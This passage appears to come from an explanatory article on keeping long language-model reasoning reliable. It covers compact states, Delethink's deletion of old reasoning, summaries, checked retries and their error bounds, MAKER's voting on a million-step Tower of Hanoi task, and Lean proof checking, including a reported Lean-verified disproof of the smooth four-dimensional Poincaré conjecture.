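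Part of the difficulty was credit assignment. In another experiment, Yuan and Xie replaced the outcome-based scores with the exact advantage of each move, which a program can calculate for these puzzles. The moves-only model then solved 54.8 per cent of Futoshiki attempts, compared with 64.8 per cent for the current-board model. The gap shrank from 75 points to 10, which suggests that the moves-only model's main difficulty had been learning from a single reward at the end. However, the two experiments are not strictly comparable, because this run also skipped the initial training on examples. Yuan and Xie attribute the remaining gap to generalisation, because the moves-only model has to learn that two lists of moves leading to the same board are equivalent, while for the current-board model they are already one state.

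They also prove a bound on how far the best policy found in training falls short of the optimum when it uses predicted states:

$$H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + 2H^3\varepsilon_{P}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the optimisation error and $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the error in the estimated advantages. $C$ is large if the best policy often visits states that the policies in training rarely reach. $\varepsilon_P$ is the probability that the predicted next state is wrong. If the state is the full history, the last term disappears, but $C$ can grow exponentially with $H$. A compact state can keep $C$ small, but the last term then remains.

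The last term grows quickly with task length. If the predictor errs once in 10,000 steps, the term is 0.2 for a ten-step task with a maximum total reward of 10. For a 100-step task, it is 200, which exceeds the maximum total reward of 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

### Most reasoning has no board

Yuan and Xie chose these puzzles because the board is a complete state that a program can update exactly. During training, the puzzle program supplied each new board. At test time, a separate 3-billion-parameter model predicted it.

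Open-ended reasoning may have no such state. Yuan and Xie suggest some equivalents, such as the current code and its test results in debugging, or the established lemmas in a mathematical proof. But it may be unclear whether a lemma has been established. A list of lemmas also omits failed approaches, so a model might try them again. At the start of an unfamiliar problem, nobody knows which details will matter later.

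The experiment also put the moves-only model at a disadvantage that ordinary reasoning models don't have. Yuan and Xie made all versions output a move without any reasoning, because models that could reason in words tended to predict future boards in their text. An ordinary chain of thought similarly records the current situation when it includes "After the rise the coat costs 100 dollars." The moves-only equivalent would be "Raise the price by 25 per cent, then lower it by 25 per cent", with no prices. The largest gaps in the table are therefore evidence for writing down the current situation, which reasoning models already do. The comparison with the version that saw all boards and moves is better evidence for deleting the earlier boards and moves.

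### Deleting old reasoning

*The Markovian Thinker* tries deletion on ordinary mathematical reasoning. Its method, Delethink, lets the model write up to 8,000 tokens after the question. It then deletes everything except the question and the last 4,000 tokens, and the model continues for up to 4,000 more. (It also keeps the first 100 tokens of the reasoning, which may contain a plan.) Write $q$ for the question and $y_{l-1}$ for the text from the previous chunk. Apart from those 100 tokens, the input to chunk $l$ is

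$$x_l = (q,\ \text{the last } m \text{ tokens of } y_{l-1}), \qquad m = 4{,}000.$$

Five chunks allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning, but the model never has more than about 8,000 of them in its input.

The model learns what to write before a deletion without explicit instructions, through GRPO, which gives each attempt's score to every token in all its chunks. If restating the key results near the end of a chunk helps later chunks succeed, training makes such restatements more likely. Credit assignment is as coarse as in ordinary GRPO because the score doesn't show which chunk omitted something important.

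Much of the ability to work in chunks was present before this training. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model that had never been trained this way did about as well with 8,000-token chunks as with its full text.

On three sets of competition problems, the trained Delethink model matched or beat a model trained with the full 24,000-token text. Ordinary training with an 8,000-token limit gave a score 5.5 points lower, so the Delethink model was using its later chunks. At test time, the ordinary model stopped improving beyond 24,000 tokens, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000.

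For solutions averaging about 95,000 tokens, the researchers estimate that training would take 7 months on a single H100 chip with this method, compared with 27 months if the model keeps the full text. Below about 30,000 tokens, the method saves no computation, because the model has to process the carried text again in each new chunk.

These results show that models seldom need the whole text to solve competition mathematics problems. The researchers measured only final answers, so the results don't show that fewer steps were wrong.

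To find a task on which Delethink would fail, the researchers also tested crosswords, because a solver needs entries from much earlier. Two larger models without Delethink training did nearly as well as usual on 7 × 7 puzzles but worse on 14 × 14 ones. With 8,000-token chunks, reducing the carried text from 7,000 tokens to 1,000 barely hurt the DeepSeek-R1 models, but a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did better with more carried text.

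### Missing and false information

When solving the earlier equation $(x-2)(x+2) = 5(x-2)$, a careful model might divide by $x-2$ and write, "This assumes that $x$ is not 2, so I must check that case later." If the carried text includes $x+2=5$ but not this reminder, the next chunk will probably give $x=3$ and stop. The model could still find the missing solution, $x=2$, because the original equation is in the input, but nothing in the carried text would prompt it to check that case.

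A false statement can become more persuasive when the text around it is deleted. Suppose the model writes "The new price is 90 dollars, though I should check that" and later repeats only "The new price is 90 dollars." If the earlier text is then deleted, the remaining text no longer includes the doubt or the working, and the model can check the price only by calculating it again.

Cai and colleagues point out that writing more reasoning doesn't recover intermediate information that is already lost. This is strictly true of information such as a tool's reply, if the model can't retrieve it again. But a model can recalculate the price of the coat from the question. Redoing a long derivation this way may take as much computation as the deletion saved.

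Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested summaries as states in *State Design Matters*, without training the models to use them. In one task, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves disks between three pegs and must never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The models received either the full history or a summary of at most 25 tokens, which they updated after each move. In another test, a program supplied the exact arrangement of the disks. The table shows average scores, where 1 means all three disks reached the goal peg.

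| Model | Full history | Model's own summary | Exact state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Llama and DeepSeek improved about two thirds as much with their own summaries as with the exact state, presumably because their summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. LLaVA-Phi3 did worst with a perfect summary, so a correct state doesn't help a model that can't interpret it.

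Summaries were less reliable in other tasks. In a game about delivering a message, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that there were "entities nearby" but left out their distances. In some navigation tasks, weaker models recorded that they had picked up an object when they hadn't, then treated the goal as complete and stopped.

The state's format also matters, even when the information is the same. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.67 on Tower of Hanoi when ordinary sentences described the disks, 0.27 with a dictionary of pegs and disks, and 0.22 with a matrix. The matrix used −1 for an empty place, and some models treated it as a disk. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored higher with the dictionary (0.45) than with sentences (0.33), but the difference was not statistically significant. Sentences were the safest choice overall, though training on a particular format might change that.

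### Retrying until a result passes

None of these methods checks what it carries forward. A check would let a system keep correct work and retry only the part that failed. Suppose a task has two independent parts, and a model solves each in 30 per cent of attempts. The chance that at least one of five complete attempts gets both parts right is $1-(1-0.09)^5$, or 38 per cent. With five separate attempts at each part, the chance of solving both is $(1-0.7^5)^2$, or 69 per cent, if the check recognises the correct answers.

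*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when the check is imperfect. At each step, the model proposes results until the check accepts one, which becomes part of the state. If the check rejects $R$ proposals in a row, the whole run stops.

Let $\rho$ be the probability that the check rejects a proposal, and $w$ the probability that a proposal is wrong but passes. Among accepted results, the share that is wrong is then

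$$\alpha = \frac{w}{1-\rho}.$$

The number of retries $R$ doesn't appear in this formula because the first proposal to pass has the same probability of being wrong whichever attempt it comes from. Retries give the model more chances to get a proposal accepted, so the run is less likely to stop early, but they don't make the accepted results more accurate.

If $\rho$ and $\alpha$ are upper limits that hold whenever everything accepted so far is correct, a chain of $N$ steps finishes with every result correct with probability at least

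$$\left[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\right]^N.$$

This is the old formula $p^t$, with the accuracy of a step split into a part that retries can improve and a part that they can't. To guarantee success with probability $1-\delta$ in the worst case, the accepted error must satisfy

$$\alpha < 1-(1-\delta)^{1/N},$$

which is roughly $\delta/N$ when $\delta$ is small. For a 95 per cent guarantee, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.5 per cent for 10 steps, 0.05 per cent for 100 and 0.005 per cent for 1,000.

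Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 100 steps and up to 12 attempts at each. The check rejects half of all proposals, and 0.02 per cent of accepted results are wrong. The chance that all 12 attempts fail at a given step is $0.5^{12}$, or about 0.00024, so the bound is

$$\left[(1-0.00024)(1-0.0002)\right]^{100} \approx 0.956.$$

The run takes fewer than 200 attempts on average, although the limits allow 1,200. Unlimited retries would raise the bound only to $0.9998^{100}$, or 98.0 per cent. If 1 per cent of accepted results were wrong, the bound could not exceed 37 per cent even with unlimited retries.

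An accepted error of 0.02 per cent is very low for a model that checks reasoning, given how often verifiers miss mistakes. Suppose 90 per cent of proposals are correct, and the verifier accepts 95 per cent of correct proposals and 25 per cent of wrong ones. Then $\alpha$ is $0.025/0.88$, or 2.8 per cent, and the bound for 100 steps is only 6 per cent, even with unlimited retries. To meet the 95 per cent target, the verifier could accept at most about one in 230 wrong proposals.

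Retries can help indirectly by making a stricter check practical. If the check rejected 90 per cent of proposals instead of half, allowing 79 attempts per step instead of 12 would keep the risk of stopping no higher. Each attempt may also take more computation, so Liu and colleagues compare checks by the computation per attempt divided by the probability of acceptance.

The guarantee assumes that attempts from the same state are independent, so it doesn't cover a model that learns from the reason for a rejection. It also describes the worst case, and a system that can repair a wrong result after accepting it may do better.

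Liu and colleagues state that their experiments do not directly test the theorem. The main experiments used pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2 per cent of the time without any context from the first, 57.2 per cent when given the first problem's answer, and 58.3 per cent when given its reasoning as well. Since the problems are unrelated, the 21-point gain from adding the answer can't come from reusing a necessary result. The prompts also contained different instructions, which may explain the gain.

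### A million steps by vote

Voting, unlike retrying, can make accepted results more accurate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that divides a task into single steps and uses a separate language model call for each. The system samples answers to a step until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other. It also discards responses whose structure suggests a higher risk of error, especially errors that several responses might share.

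The task was Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. MAKER completed it without a single error. To see how voting makes this possible, suppose each sample is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong samples agree with each other, which is the worst case. By a standard result about random walks, the right answer wins the vote with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

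At $p = 0.99$, a model without voting has practically no chance of finishing a million steps. Requiring a voting lead of $k = 3$ reduces the error rate per step to about one in a million. The chance of completing the task is then 34 per cent, and it rises to 99 per cent with $k = 4$. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The state is a short list of disks on three pegs, so each call can work without the history. A simple rule determines the only correct next move, which makes votes easy to count. A step in a proof can have many good continuations in different words, so votes would be split among them.

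Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one. If the model wrongly answers "The new price is 90 dollars" in 60 per cent of samples, a larger $k$ makes that answer more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) points out that MAKER relies on random redundancy rather than a deterministic check.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that does check every step deterministically. One of the most widely used is Lean. Its state is a list of goals, each consisting of a statement still to prove and the assumptions available for proving it. For the coat problem, the only goal could be

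$$\vdash\ 80 - 80 \times 1.25 \times 0.75 = 5,$$

where the symbol $\vdash$ marks the statement to prove. A command can close a goal, replace it with a simpler one or split it into several. When none are left, Lean displays "All goals completed!" The goals don't record how the proof reached them, so two different routes can lead to the same state.

Keeping a checked list of unproved goals prevents several mistakes that verifiers often miss. If a model falsely claims that the new price is 90 dollars, the claim becomes a new goal that the model can't prove. To cancel $x-2$ from both sides of an equation, the model has to prove that $x-2$ isn't zero. In a proof by cases, a forgotten case remains on the list.

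Lean doesn't prevent dead ends, though. To prove "P or Q", a model may choose to prove P, and Lean accepts this choice even if only Q is provable.

Lean also can't tell whether the theorem is the one that somebody wanted to prove. According to Lean's reference manual, the program can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. If a person or a model writes the coat problem as

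$$80 - (80 \times 1.25 - 80 \times 0.25) = 0,$$

Lean will accept a proof of the equation, because the equation is true. But the equation takes the fall as 25 per cent of the starting price, so it answers a different question.

False assumptions are dangerous for the same reason. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's manual gives an example in which a user adds a false axiom and then proves that 2 = 5. Every step after the axiom is valid, as with a carried error. Careful checkers therefore list the axioms that a proof uses and compare its final statement with a trusted version. The manual notes that this comparison, too, is meaningful only if the trusted version is correct.

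A recent result in topology shows how much a reader still has to check. Two spaces are topologically equivalent if a reversible map between them is continuous in both directions, and smoothly equivalent if such a map is smooth in both directions. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that every smooth space topologically equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to it. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture and supplied a Lean proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof, which uses only the standard axioms and skips no steps.

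Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) counted 327,902 lines in the OpenAI files it downloaded. The statement of the conjecture takes only a few lines, which OpenAI adapted from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. To know whether the conjecture is false, a reader needs to check only those lines and the standard definitions they rely on. A bad definition elsewhere could make the proof differ from the argument in OpenAI's papers, but it could not make the theorem false.

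Even those few lines take some expertise to understand. The formal version covers spaces that are *homotopy equivalent* to the sphere, which is in general a looser condition than topological equivalence. A counterexample to the formal version is still a counterexample to the conjecture, because Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that any four-dimensional space satisfying the looser condition for the sphere also satisfies the stricter one. Lean accepted the proof without that fact, but a reader needs it to connect the formal theorem to the conjecture.

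The accepted theorem establishes that at least one such exotic sphere exists. OpenAI's papers also argue that there are infinitely many, but the formal theorem does not cover that claim. The papers give another argument for the main result using lasagna modules, objects that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) notes that this argument has no Lean proof yet and invites readers to help write one.
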